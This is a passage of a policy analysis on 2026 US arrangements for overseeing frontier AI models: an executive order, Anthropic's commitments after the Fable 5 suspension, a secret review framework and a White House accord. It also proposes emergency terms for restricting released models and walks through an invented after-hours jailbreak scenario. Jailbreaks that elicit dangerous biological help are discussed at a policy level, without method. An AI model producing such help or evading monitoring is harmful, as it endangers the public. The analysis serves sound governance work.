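Besides the US institute's agreements, four American documents from 2026 deal with how the government and AI developers should handle advanced models: an executive order, a list of promises Anthropic made after the Fable 5 suspension, a confidential framework for reviewing models, and an accord six companies signed at the White House. The order and, as far as outsiders can tell, the framework apply almost entirely to the weeks before release. Anthropic's promises and the accord also cover models in service, but they commit companies only to report problems or fix them. None of the four seems to set out how an official could ask for a restriction.

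### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed the order a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mostly concerns defending computer systems, but Section 3, "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", concerns the AI models themselves.

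Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest ones. They had to consult several other officials, including the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST. The order doesn't mention the US institute, although testing models for such abilities is one of its main tasks.

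A model that exceeds the classified test's threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting White House and other officials. The definition depends on what a model can do, not on whether it is on sale, so the director could presumably designate a model that the public already uses, for example if researchers found that an older model hacked far better when connected to new software. But the designation would change nothing for that model, because the steps that follow from it in Section 3 all take place before release.

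The test's secrecy could still cause trouble later. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". In his letter, Senator Budd took this to mean that the NSA director decides what to share, though the text may give the director a decision only over the designation. Either way, a developer might be told that its model had crossed a threshold but not what the threshold was. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the government could also widen or narrow its review without telling the public.

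Under the order, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners". That is earlier than press reports usually suggest, since they describe the period as the 30 days before public release. If a company gave a model to selected partners on June 1 and to everyone on July 1, the government's 30 days would end on June 1. The filters meant for the public version might not be finished by then, so testers could miss weaknesses that matter after public release. The order doesn't provide for any access after the partner release. To examine the public version, officials would have to use the institute's own agreements, which cover testing after release.

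Developers can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the order doesn't give criteria for choosing them or explain how to remove one. This would matter after release, because a list of approved users is a way to restrict a model. Commerce used such a list to bring back Mythos 5, but it acted under export law, not the order.

Under another clause, CISA is to make it easier for agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". This could help small organizations that can't afford a security team. It would also make any later restriction more harmful, since a rural hospital that relied on a model to find flaws in its systems would have few alternatives if the model were suddenly withdrawn.

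Section 2(d) sets up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, through which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate their search for software flaws. It is meant to prevent duplicate scans, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which to patch first. This work continues for as long as models are in use, but it covers flaws that AI finds in other software, not flaws in the AI itself. If Fable 5 found a hole in a bank's payment system, the clearinghouse could help get it patched. A jailbreak of Fable 5, however, would not obviously count as a "software vulnerability". The flaws that the US institute found in ChatGPT Agent fit the term better, because they could have let an attacker take control of a computer.

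Section 3 ends by saying that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This clause limits only what officials can do on the basis of Section 3, and Section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce imposed a license requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which didn't contradict the clause because it was based on export law. Anthropic couldn't have enforced the clause in court either, because the order creates no rights against the government.

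Section 4 does apply once a model is in service, but to its users. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It doesn't require the developer to change the model that an attacker used.

### Anthropic's promises of June 30

On the day Commerce lifted the export controls, Anthropic published four commitments, which it described as partly a continuation of existing work with the government and partly new proposals. The company had spent the previous ten weeks working with officials on the approach in the executive order, so it was helping to build the voluntary system when Commerce sent its letter.

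Anthropic promised that when a model significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards for testing before release. Its technical staff will work alongside the testers. The company also promised to set up dedicated teams and provide computing power for joint research, and to work toward a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

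Only the commitment to "rapid information sharing on safeguards" clearly concerns models in service. When a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse is discovered, Anthropic will quickly investigate it, decide how urgent it is and notify "appropriate government counterparts". It will then share the safeguards it builds in response so that the government can test them. Anthropic will also give officials its threat intelligence reports, which describe attempts to misuse its models, before it publishes them, and it will take part in the new clearinghouse.

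This is more than NIST has announced about any of the institute's agreements, and it could give officials the evidence of misuse that testers lack. In September, Anthropic reported shutting down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News. If the company kept its promise, officials knew about those cases before the report came out.

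But Anthropic promised only to give notice. It didn't offer to limit a model while officials studied a jailbreak, or to wait for their view before deciding that a fix was good enough. If government testers told the company that a new filter was weak, it could keep selling the model while it considered their advice.

Anthropic also decides which jailbreaks are "significant". It rated the jailbreak that led to the export order as minor, so its promise might not have required notice. Given what happened in June, Anthropic would probably report a similar finding now, but the promise doesn't clearly require it to.

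Notice alone wouldn't have prevented the June dispute, because officials already knew about the jailbreak and disagreed with Anthropic about how serious it was. Hearing about it directly from Anthropic might have started the conversation earlier and made it friendlier, but it wouldn't have settled whose judgment counted.

Anthropic made the commitments in a company announcement that no official signed, so it can change them on its own. They also don't bind its competitors. Anthropic seems to have seen this as a weakness, because it wrote in the same post that the rules should be "codified in strong regulation" and apply equally to all frontier developers.

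### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework that Section 3 called for was ready by its deadline at the start of August. On August 3 a White House official confirmed this but wouldn't say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order had told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers". Yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't seen the details the day before officials were due to brief them, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

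Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials at the briefing told a handful of companies that the framework would stay private and that the administration would hold a public event later that month to promote it. The order doesn't require publication, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes. CBS News found on September 10 that the White House still hadn't released the text, and there seem to be no reports of its release since.

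The public therefore knows about the framework only from people who attended the briefing or heard about it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This is looser than the order, which based the category on a measured ability to hack, so developers could expect a score to decide whether a model was covered.

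Officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Testing at that stage is more realistic because the safeguards should be nearly complete, but it leaves less time for repairs, so some problems that testers find could remain at release. During a review of up to 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments that keep detailed access logs. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", which Nolan took to mean that a company might be unable to use its own model freely during the review.

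If Nolan is right, the framework includes a restriction, but it applies to the developer's staff and ends before the public gets the model. Nobody has reported a comparable measure for a model in service, or that the framework covers what should happen if reviewers find a problem on day 29 or someone else finds one a week after launch.

The framework contains one known statement about released models. Axios reports that the framework excludes open models and explicitly states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them after release. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for those models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

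No report mentions a similar reassurance for closed models. Officials may have given the one about released open models because companies such as Nvidia, whose staff attended the meetings, wanted a clear promise. A lawyer could argue instead that officials thought the framework might otherwise affect released models in general, but that is less likely, and one secondhand sentence is weak evidence for it.

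Government reviews had begun before the framework was ready, and Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror them. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 in a limited preview before its general release in July. Limiting access before general release disrupts few customers, so a framework can sensibly focus on this period. But such a framework can't address a jailbreak that researchers find after release, as they did with Fable 5.

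OpenAI later submitted its Astra model for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive", according to CBS News. Altman disclosed this voluntarily, as neither the companies nor the administration have to publish a review's results or reveal that it took place. So if a company limits a model after a review, its customers may not know whether the government was involved.

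Critics have objected more to the secrecy than to the testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules for advanced AI, compared the framework to a rulebook that only the regulated companies can read. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually favors lighter regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Companies can decline to take part, but a person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A company with that motive would also hesitate to refuse a request about a product already on sale.

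The secrecy also affects people who might learn of a problem after release. Companies that missed the briefing can't tell whether their models are covered, and allied governments don't know whether they could become trusted partners. The EU declined to comment on this to Axios, and the UK didn't respond. If UK AISI found a flaw in a model that had gone through a US review, it couldn't look up which US official to tell.

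### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement of how companies should control their own models. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Meta had been the last major American developer without a testing agreement.

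Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign. Both companies resell other developers' models. If an audit led Anthropic to limit one of its models, the accord wouldn't commit Amazon or Microsoft to do the same, though their contracts with Anthropic might cover this.

The accord has four layers of controls. On December 3, officials met the signatories to agree on dates for putting the controls in place (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

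| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and how they behave | Announce a process by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
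| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the reports | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 to review compliance |

The accord applies after release. The companies agreed to monitor their models "during training and deployment" for risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the text at length. They also agreed to ensure that models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways". An agent that broke into a hospital's network while working for a customer would be the kind of failure the accord is meant to prevent.

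It is less clear whether the companies must then act on the model. The opening of the accord refers to processes that ensure "any issues are promptly identified and resolved", which is the closest any of the four documents comes to a duty to act on a released model. But resolving an issue could mean anything from adjusting a filter to withdrawing the product, and the signatories didn't define "promptly". In the part about the internal team, the "issues" seem to be mainly faults in the controls. If a monitor failed to detect that a model was hacking, the team would have to repair the monitor but wouldn't necessarily have to stop the model in the meantime.

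The board committee is the most likely to force a restriction. Its job includes making sure the company fixes any problem the teams and auditors identify, and directors can overrule a product manager who wants to keep a model on sale. Much depends on how independent the directors are and how often they meet. An annual review would be too slow in an emergency, and the only meeting planned so far is due by the end of January.

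The accord gives the government no role in this. Companies don't have to report problems to an agency, and the auditors report to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The six companies plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and have agreed that the audits need standards, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). The deadline for hiring auditors comes before any date for writing those standards, so the first audits may be hard to compare.

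Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court will enforce it as an agreement. A company that breaks its promises could still face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that deceive consumers. The FTC was already investigating several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). If a company told customers that outside auditors were checking its models when they weren't, the FTC might treat that as deception. Any penalty would be for the false statement, and it could come long after the harm.

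The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. If Congress copied the text into law unchanged, companies would have to monitor models in service and fix any problems they found, but officials still couldn't request a restriction.

### Since October

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due around the beginning of February 2027. Baker Botts adds that the group will consider how existing liability law could hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing, and that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is one of its vice chairs.

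Liability could affect released models more than any of the four documents. A company that expected to pay for the damage its model caused would have a strong reason to limit the model as soon as it learned of a dangerous flaw, whether or not an official contacted it. It might also become warier of the institutes, since a government tester's report would show that the company knew about the flaw. This drawback seems manageable if the law rewards companies that act quickly on such reports.

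Congress has moved more slowly. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, said that AI governance shouldn't be "buried inside the national security apparatus", according to Nolan. Her objection applies to the June order, which leaves the main decision to the head of the NSA. The US institute would be an obvious candidate for a role under such a law, because it is a civilian body that already tests the models. But legal standing alone would only make the institute harder to abolish. It would need separate powers to restrict a product, or at least to make a developer respond to a finding.

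By August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and backing, according to the Associated Press. Outside observers disagree about the institute's informal move toward the White House. Some worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and funding. Both could easily happen, and the institute might then find more flaws in released models but have less freedom to disclose them.

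## Which emergency terms are missing, and what would they have to settle?

An emergency term is a clause that settles in advance who may ask for urgent action on a released model, on what grounds, how fast the action should happen and how long it should last. None of the published memoranda has one, and nobody has announced one in the unpublished agreements. Before the US institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, policy researchers had worked out most of what such a clause would need.

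### Where the idea comes from

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines what a developer should do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. This could happen because testers missed something or because users later found a way to make the model more capable. Drawing on how companies handle computer break-ins, the paper argues that a developer should decide beforehand which findings call for action, who can order it, which customers need a backup, and what has to happen before the model returns to service.

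One paper, written mainly for companies, calls for developers to set up lines of communication and response plans with government agencies, but it leaves open who should share the authority to restrict a model. An agreement with an institute would have to answer that question.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three hypothetical emergencies from the government's side. In one, people find a cheap way around a model's safeguards within months of its release and use the model to help develop biological weapons. The developer in that scenario has published the model's weights, so the paper concentrates on prevention. But the weaknesses it identifies in government would matter just as much for a hosted model. A junior official might receive an alarming report and not know whom to tell, or a senior official might not understand why it was alarming. The paper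 recommends written plans with agreed triggers, contact details for people at AI companies and computing providers, and regular drills.

The proposals of 2026 came mostly out of the Fable 5 dispute. In late June, a person familiar with the talks told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic and the government were working on a policy framework for similar future situations. When Anthropic announced its draft scale for jailbreaks days later, Fortune (2026) described the plan as including a shared playbook for responding to them. But the scale grades jailbreaks and the playbook is for developers, so neither would set out how an official should make a request.

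On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of a broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, it would require transparency reports from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, along with independent verification and protection for whistleblowers. These provisions might help officials learn of problems sooner, but they don't cover what happens after that.

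### What a clause would have to settle

An emergency term would have to settle what evidence triggers a restriction. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could act on clear evidence that someone is using its model to design a new pathogen. An institute's testers would rarely have such evidence because they don't see customers' records. The institute's trigger would have to rest on a test result, such as a jailbreak that reliably gets dangerous help people can't easily find elsewhere.

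The evidence should also be in writing, but by Anthropic's account it wasn't in June. Two days after the order, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the jailbreak was believed to be the one UK AISI had been developing, but the order followed Amazon's report. Outsiders can hardly judge whether a restriction is justified if they don't know which finding led to it.

**Who may ask, and whom they call.** *Deployment corrections*, by O'Brien and colleagues, mentions Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production. That works inside one company, but more than ten agencies take part in the US taskforce, so a developer could get several calls about the same flaw, each asking for something different. Assuming an institute is the right body to ask at all, the clause should name one office and a deputy. The developer would need to name someone who can act at any hour. In one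 of the paper's scenarios, a model starts misbehaving after midnight while the chief executive and head of security are asleep, and the leader of the night team shuts it down under a written plan.

One missing term is how quickly a developer must respond. A developer can acknowledge a call in an hour and limit some accounts in a few more, but training a new filter may take days, so a clause needs a separate deadline for each step. It also has to set when the time starts to run. Under Anthropic's own plan for severe jailbreaks, the time starts only "upon confirmation of severity", so the company controls the start.

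O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of measures: limits on who can use a model, limits on how much they can use it, removal of features, bans on particular uses, and shutdown. A cap on requests per hour would slow an attacker who needs thousands of attempts, but would do little against a jailbreak that works the first time. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for shutdown. An emergency clause should do the same, so that officials with a preliminary finding could ask for a mild measure while they gathered more evidence. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which builds on their framework, adds that these measures depend on continuous logging and monitoring. Without logs, a developer couldn't tell whether a restriction was working.

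**Notice to resellers and foreign partners.** An institute has no contract with the cloud companies that resell a model, but the developer does. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers require any partner holding a model's weights to carry out the developer's restrictions. An emergency term could commit the developer to pass on a restriction by a set time. Foreign governments also need to know about restrictions, because their citizens use the same models. Australia and the UK have agreed to share information on emerging risks. Japan's institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, but Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) describes an exchange of information on methods of evaluating models, which Japanese officials couldn't rely on for a warning.

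**Confidentiality.** The attack has to stay secret until the developer has blocked it, but the restriction usually doesn't, since customers will notice it. Software companies already use coordinated disclosure, in which affected suppliers hear about a flaw early so they can fix it before the public learns of it. A clause could adopt that practice and add a date on which the secrecy ends.

**Liability for losses.** Some customers' contracts guarantee a minimum level of service. O'Brien and colleagues want those contracts to make exceptions for emergencies, so that developers aren't pressured to bring back a dangerous model. They also suggest that developers could pool their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. An institute can't rewrite a developer's contracts, but it could ask the developer to include the exception. The institute's agreement with the developer should also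 say whether the government pays anything if its warning proves wrong. The government probably wouldn't, and developers should know that before they sign.

A third party should be able to review a disputed restriction. O'Brien and colleagues point to the COVID-19 vaccine trials, in which companies paused after a participant fell ill, and an independent board investigated and recommended whether to restart. They admit that this can be cumbersome, because AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial. An AI developer would want an answer in days, so the reviewers would need to be chosen beforehand.

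O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for returning a model to service after it has proved capable of catastrophic failure, ideally with outside testing. That bar should not apply to every restriction, because a developer would hesitate to tighten a filter if it expected months of negotiation before it could loosen the filter again. Minor measures should end automatically after a few days unless someone shows why they should continue.

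### What the existing documents contain

In the table, "not announced" means that the text is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the term exists. "Absent" means that the text is public and lacks the term. The last column covers the June executive order, Anthropic's promises and the White House Accord. The confidential framework for reviewing models would be marked "unknown" in nearly every row.

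| Term | US institute's agreements | Five UK memoranda | Public US commitments of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and evidence | Unknown: not announced | Absent | Partly present: Anthropic will report "significant" jailbreaks |
| Who asks and whom they call | Unknown: the institute is the main contact for testing, but NIST has announced none for restrictions | Absent | Absent: Anthropic refers only to "appropriate government counterparts" |
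| Time to answer | Unknown: not announced | Absent | Partly present: "quickly", "promptly", no hours |
| Range of measures | Unknown: NIST mentions only "voluntary product improvements" | Absent | Absent: companies choose the fix |
| Notice to resellers and foreign partners | Unknown: not announced | Absent | Absent |
| Confidentiality | Partly present: confidential sharing of test results | Absent | Absent for restrictions |
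| Liability for losses | Unknown: not announced | Absent | Absent |
| Review | Unknown: not announced | Absent | Partly present: the accord's auditors and directors check a company's controls |
| Way back into service | Unknown: not announced | Absent | Partly present: Anthropic will share new safeguards for testing |

The British column is the most certain and possibly the least informative, since UK AISI's own testing arrangements remain unpublished.

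Most of the partial entries in the last column come from Anthropic alone. Where no clause exists, an official who calls a developer has to rely on the company's own plans. Anthropic says its compliance framework, written for California's SB 53 and other rules, covers how it responds to safety incidents. The framework probably leads to a competent response inside the company, but it gives the official no say in that response.

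### An invented Friday evening

Suppose a tester at the US institute is studying a model that a San Francisco company released two months ago. The company sells it directly and through three cloud providers. At 8pm in Washington, she finds that pasting one paragraph before a question gets the public version to give detailed help with a dangerous pathogen. The method works in 17 of 20 attempts and costs less than a dollar.

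With a clause on evidence, she would know to collect the results of repeated attempts on the public version, a biologist's opinion of the answers, and older models' answers to the same questions. This takes until 9:30pm. Without the clause, she has to guess how much evidence is enough, and she might raise the alarm after one lucky answer or spend the whole weekend perfecting her report.

The contact clause applies at 9:30pm, when her director calls the company's emergency number and reaches the engineer on duty. Without an agreed contact, the director would email the employee who normally arranges tests, who has left for the weekend. A colleague at another agency would then hear about the problem and call someone senior he once met at a conference. By 11pm the company would have two requests from the government, one for a better filter and one for a shutdown.

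The director sends the working attack at 10pm through a secure channel, under the confidentiality clause. This step might work even today, because the US agreements already provide for confidential sharing of results. It is less clear what the company may tell its cloud providers.

The clause also needs a deadline. Suppose it gives the company two hours to confirm the problem and until 8am to limit the model or refuse in writing, and the company reproduces the attack by 11:30pm. Without a deadline, the company could promise to look at the report on Monday and break no commitment. Even OpenAI's impressive repair of ChatGPT Agent took up to one business day, which could mean Monday evening for a problem reported on Friday night.

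At midnight the company picks from the agreed measures. It can't train a reliable filter overnight, so it sends biology questions from most accounts to an older model and keeps full access for a list of hospitals and vaccine laboratories. If the two sides had not discussed the list beforehand, they might spend the night arguing about shutting the model down for everyone, as happened in June.

The attack still works through the three cloud providers. The company notifies them all at 12:30am, as the notice clause requires, and two apply the restriction within an hour. The third has few staff on duty and takes until 5am. If the company's contracts didn't oblige the providers to act, anyone it had blocked could open an account with one of them and continue the attack, so the restriction would inconvenience honest customers and barely slow the attackers.

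At 8am on Saturday, the institute tells its partners in London, Canberra and Tokyo that a restriction is in force and why, without describing the attack. If nobody had agreed to do this, British testers might see the model's answers change and waste the day trying to find out why.

By noon, a Danish drug company that wasn't on the list of approved customers has complained that the older model spoiled an overnight analysis. Its contract has an exception for safety emergencies, so the company gets a credit instead of damages. Without that exception, the developer's lawyers would have had a reason to oppose the restriction when the engineers wanted to apply it at midnight.

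A new filter is ready on Sunday afternoon. The institute attacks it for six hours and gets nothing useful, so the company restores full service on Monday morning, as the clause on returning to service allows. Without that clause, the company might lift the restriction before anyone independent had tested the filter, or keep the restriction for months because nobody was responsible for ending it.

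The following week an outside reviewer reads the log and finds that the list of approved customers was too short and the third cloud was too slow. Both sides correct their plans. Without a review, the next tester to find a serious flaw on a Friday would run into the same problems.

In a real case, the biologist might be unsure, or the company might reproduce the attack in only two of 20 attempts. The clause couldn't settle a disagreement over such evidence, but it would specify what both sides should do while they disagreed.

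### The case against writing such terms

Emergency terms could make developers less willing to let institutes test their models. Access is voluntary, and a company may offer less of it if any finding could lead to a request to restrict a product. Companies would fear such requests because, as O'Brien and colleagues explain, restrictions break customers' software, reduce revenue and can send buyers to less cautious competitors. An institute that insisted on a strict clause might lose the access it needs to find flaws.

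This objection is weakest in the US, where developers already face informal requests and, since June, the risk of an order. A clause that lets the company refuse adds little to that pressure, and it gives the company written evidence, an agreed deadline and a list of milder measures.

The reply is weaker in Britain, where UK AISI has no such power behind it and has already missed early access to Mythos 5.1. The institute could start with the terms least threatening to developers, such as a contact number and a deadline for acknowledging a call. Using the same text for every developer would also reduce their fear of losing customers to a competitor that hadn't signed.

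A technical threshold written for this year's models could also be meaningless in a year, especially if it depends on what other models can do. Phone numbers, deadlines and rules for ending a restriction don't depend much on how capable models are, so the parties could put only the thresholds in an annex and revise it every few months. NIST renegotiated its first two agreements in less than two years, so revision is possible. Drills like those Wasil and colleagues recommend would catch simpler failures, such as a contact who has changed jobs.

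A more serious concern is that making requests easier will produce more of them, some based on weak evidence. O'Brien and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms lead staff to ignore alarms, and that needless withdrawals harm everyone. A company that had twice restricted its model unnecessarily might respond slowly to a third request, even if the danger was real.

However, officials don't currently have to meet any standard of evidence before they make a request, so a written standard would probably prevent more weak requests than it encouraged. The institute could also publish how many requests it makes each year and how many the reviewers thought were justified. That would embarrass an institute that kept raising false alarms, without revealing any attack.

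Political pressure is harder to deal with. An official who wanted to punish a company could fill in the form correctly and attach a real but trivial jailbreak. A reviewer might catch this, but only after the restriction had harmed the company. The right to refuse helps only if a developer can use it without being punished, and an institute can't promise that on behalf of the Pentagon or the Commerce Department. Someone who could speak for the whole administration would have to sign the clause. Otherwise, a developer might reasonably treat each request as the first step toward an order.

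## Can testing access become a channel for restriction requests?

If officials want to ask a developer to restrict a model, the institutes are the obvious messengers, because their staff already attack the models and talk to the engineers who run them. Testing could lead to a restriction in four ways:

- The institute reports a weakness and the developer fixes it.
- The institute passes a finding to an agency that can issue an order.
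- Officials use continued testing or approval as leverage.
- The institute checks a repair before a restricted model returns to service.

Developers have fixed problems in their models many times, and the US institute has checked one fix before a model returned to service. Nobody has shown that an institute's finding led to an order to restrict a model. Officials have pressured companies, but mostly to accept testing.

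### What has happened so far

The 2025 repairs, including OpenAI's one-day fix to ChatGPT Agent, show that an institute's report can change a product quickly. Some of these changes were mild restrictions, since an institute that reports a jailbreak is usually asking the developer to block something, even if nobody calls it a restriction request. No institute is publicly known to have asked a developer to go further, such as by removing a feature or limiting who can use a model.

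A finding by the US institute could easily reach BIS, the export control bureau, which can issue orders. Both are in the Commerce Department and answer to Lutnick. Even so, the June order against Anthropic seems to have followed Amazon's finding rather than one by the institute. Kessler said that assessing the risk was the institute's job, but his remark is too vague to show otherwise. According to CyberScoop, Amazon's report convinced officials that serious jailbreaks of Fable 5 were about to follow, a prediction the institute could have tested.

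Better evidence might not have helped, though. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior administration official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the concerns, which had damaged the government's trust. If that was the main reason, officials were reacting to the company's attitude as much as to its model. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, expects such interventions to become more frequent as models grow more powerful. An institute's finding may well contribute to a future intervention.

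The clearest examples of leverage come from people who don't run tests. Kessler reminded companies that BIS had tools it could use if they ignored the voluntary testing framework, and Anthropic promised earlier and deeper access to its models on the day Commerce lifted the order. In both cases the government gained more testing. Nobody has reported an official threatening to delay a test, or to publish a bad result, unless a company restricted a product. The White House has made a threat to publish less likely by stopping the US institute from publishing.

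UK AISI has hardly any leverage over developers. Anthropic, for example, could withhold Mythos 5.1 from it without any obvious consequences.

The only known check before a model's return came in June, when the US institute tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards. It isn't clear whether Commerce required a good result before lifting the controls. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to approve the model and "to ensure alignment across the US Government", according to CyberScoop. This suggests several agencies had to be satisfied, perhaps about more than the filter.

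Without a time limit, a check like this could turn into a licensing system. A model would stay restricted until the government institute tested the repair, which could take a long time because the institute is small. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, found a related problem in a proposal for mandatory testing before release. Under the proposal, the government institute couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if the institute missed its deadline. The testing requirement would therefore depend on the institute having enough staff to meet its deadlines.

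For a model that is already restricted, a deadline would help more. The restriction could end automatically if the institute found no fault in the repair within, say, five days. Some repairs would go into service untested, but customers wouldn't have to wait for the institute to clear its backlog.

### Reasons to use the testing channel

The institutes' staff already know whom to call, which is a useful advantage because a developer otherwise deals with many offices at once. In the ten weeks before June 30, Anthropic worked on the executive order's approach with the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies. Those contacts didn't prevent a dispute over a jailbreak from ending in a letter from a cabinet secretary.

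The testers also know the models. A scientist who has spent weeks attacking a company's filters can tell whether a new jailbreak is a variation on an old one and which layer of protection failed. An export official would need someone to explain that, and outside office hours might rely on whoever had called most recently.

A test result is also evidence that both sides can inspect. In June, Anthropic had to guess what the government was relying on. According to its statement in The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*, it had reviewed a report that it believed was "the basis of the government's directive". An institute could instead send the company the exact prompts, the answers and the number of attempts. The company could run the prompts itself, and both could compare the results with those of older models. They would then be discussing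 the same jailbreak, even if they disagreed about what it meant.

Finally, unlike Amazon, an institute has no product to sell. Amazon has invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic but also sells competing models that the June order didn't cover, according to *Investor and Informant*. At least five other companies contacted officials in the two days before the order. Selling competing models made Amazon's motives an issue, but it doesn't show that Amazon acted out of self-interest, since an investor loses money when its investment goes offline.

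It's also unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. According to *the once and future fable 2*, an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the new model, while Fortune couldn't establish whether the White House had requested the tests. If a finding came from an institute, everyone would at least know who did the test and why.

### Reasons to keep requests out of it

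Developers share more with the institutes than they have to. In 2025 OpenAI let UK AISI see the reasoning of its monitoring models and try unfinished safeguards. A company's lawyers would be far more careful with that material if it could be used to shut down a product. The lawyers might also want to join the weekly calls with the institute, which would make engineers less willing to admit that a filter was weak.

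There is little evidence on how far developers would pull back from testing. Analysts quoted in a June Wall Street Journal report, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, thought companies might change their release plans if they feared national security officials would call a model risky and delay it. But no developer has publicly reduced an institute's access for that reason. Anthropic offered the US government more access after the June order, though it had little freedom to offer less.

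Another objection is that a body that measures a product shouldn't also police it. Testers who can shut down a product may look for reasons to use that power, or avoid alarming results because of the trouble they cause. But the two jobs can be combined, as they are in other industries. The Associated Press compares the US institute with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards. That agency can also order a recall after giving the manufacturer a chance to respond.

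The highway agency usually buys the cars it rates from dealers, so it doesn't need a manufacturer's goodwill to test them. An AI institute, however, can do something similar only with the public version of a model, so the risk of losing access is much greater for tests of the model's underlying abilities than for attacks on the public version.

The third objection is that informal pressure escapes review. If a tester says on a call that her colleagues elsewhere in government are worried, the company might restrict its model without anyone writing down a request or a reason. Customers would see only that the model had changed. More routine contact between the institute and the company makes it harder to notice when advice has become an instruction.

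### The law on informal pressure

US courts have dealt with this problem mainly under the First Amendment, which protects speech from the government. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't ban a book, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and a police officer later visited them. The Supreme Court ruled that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributors were legally free to ignore the lists.

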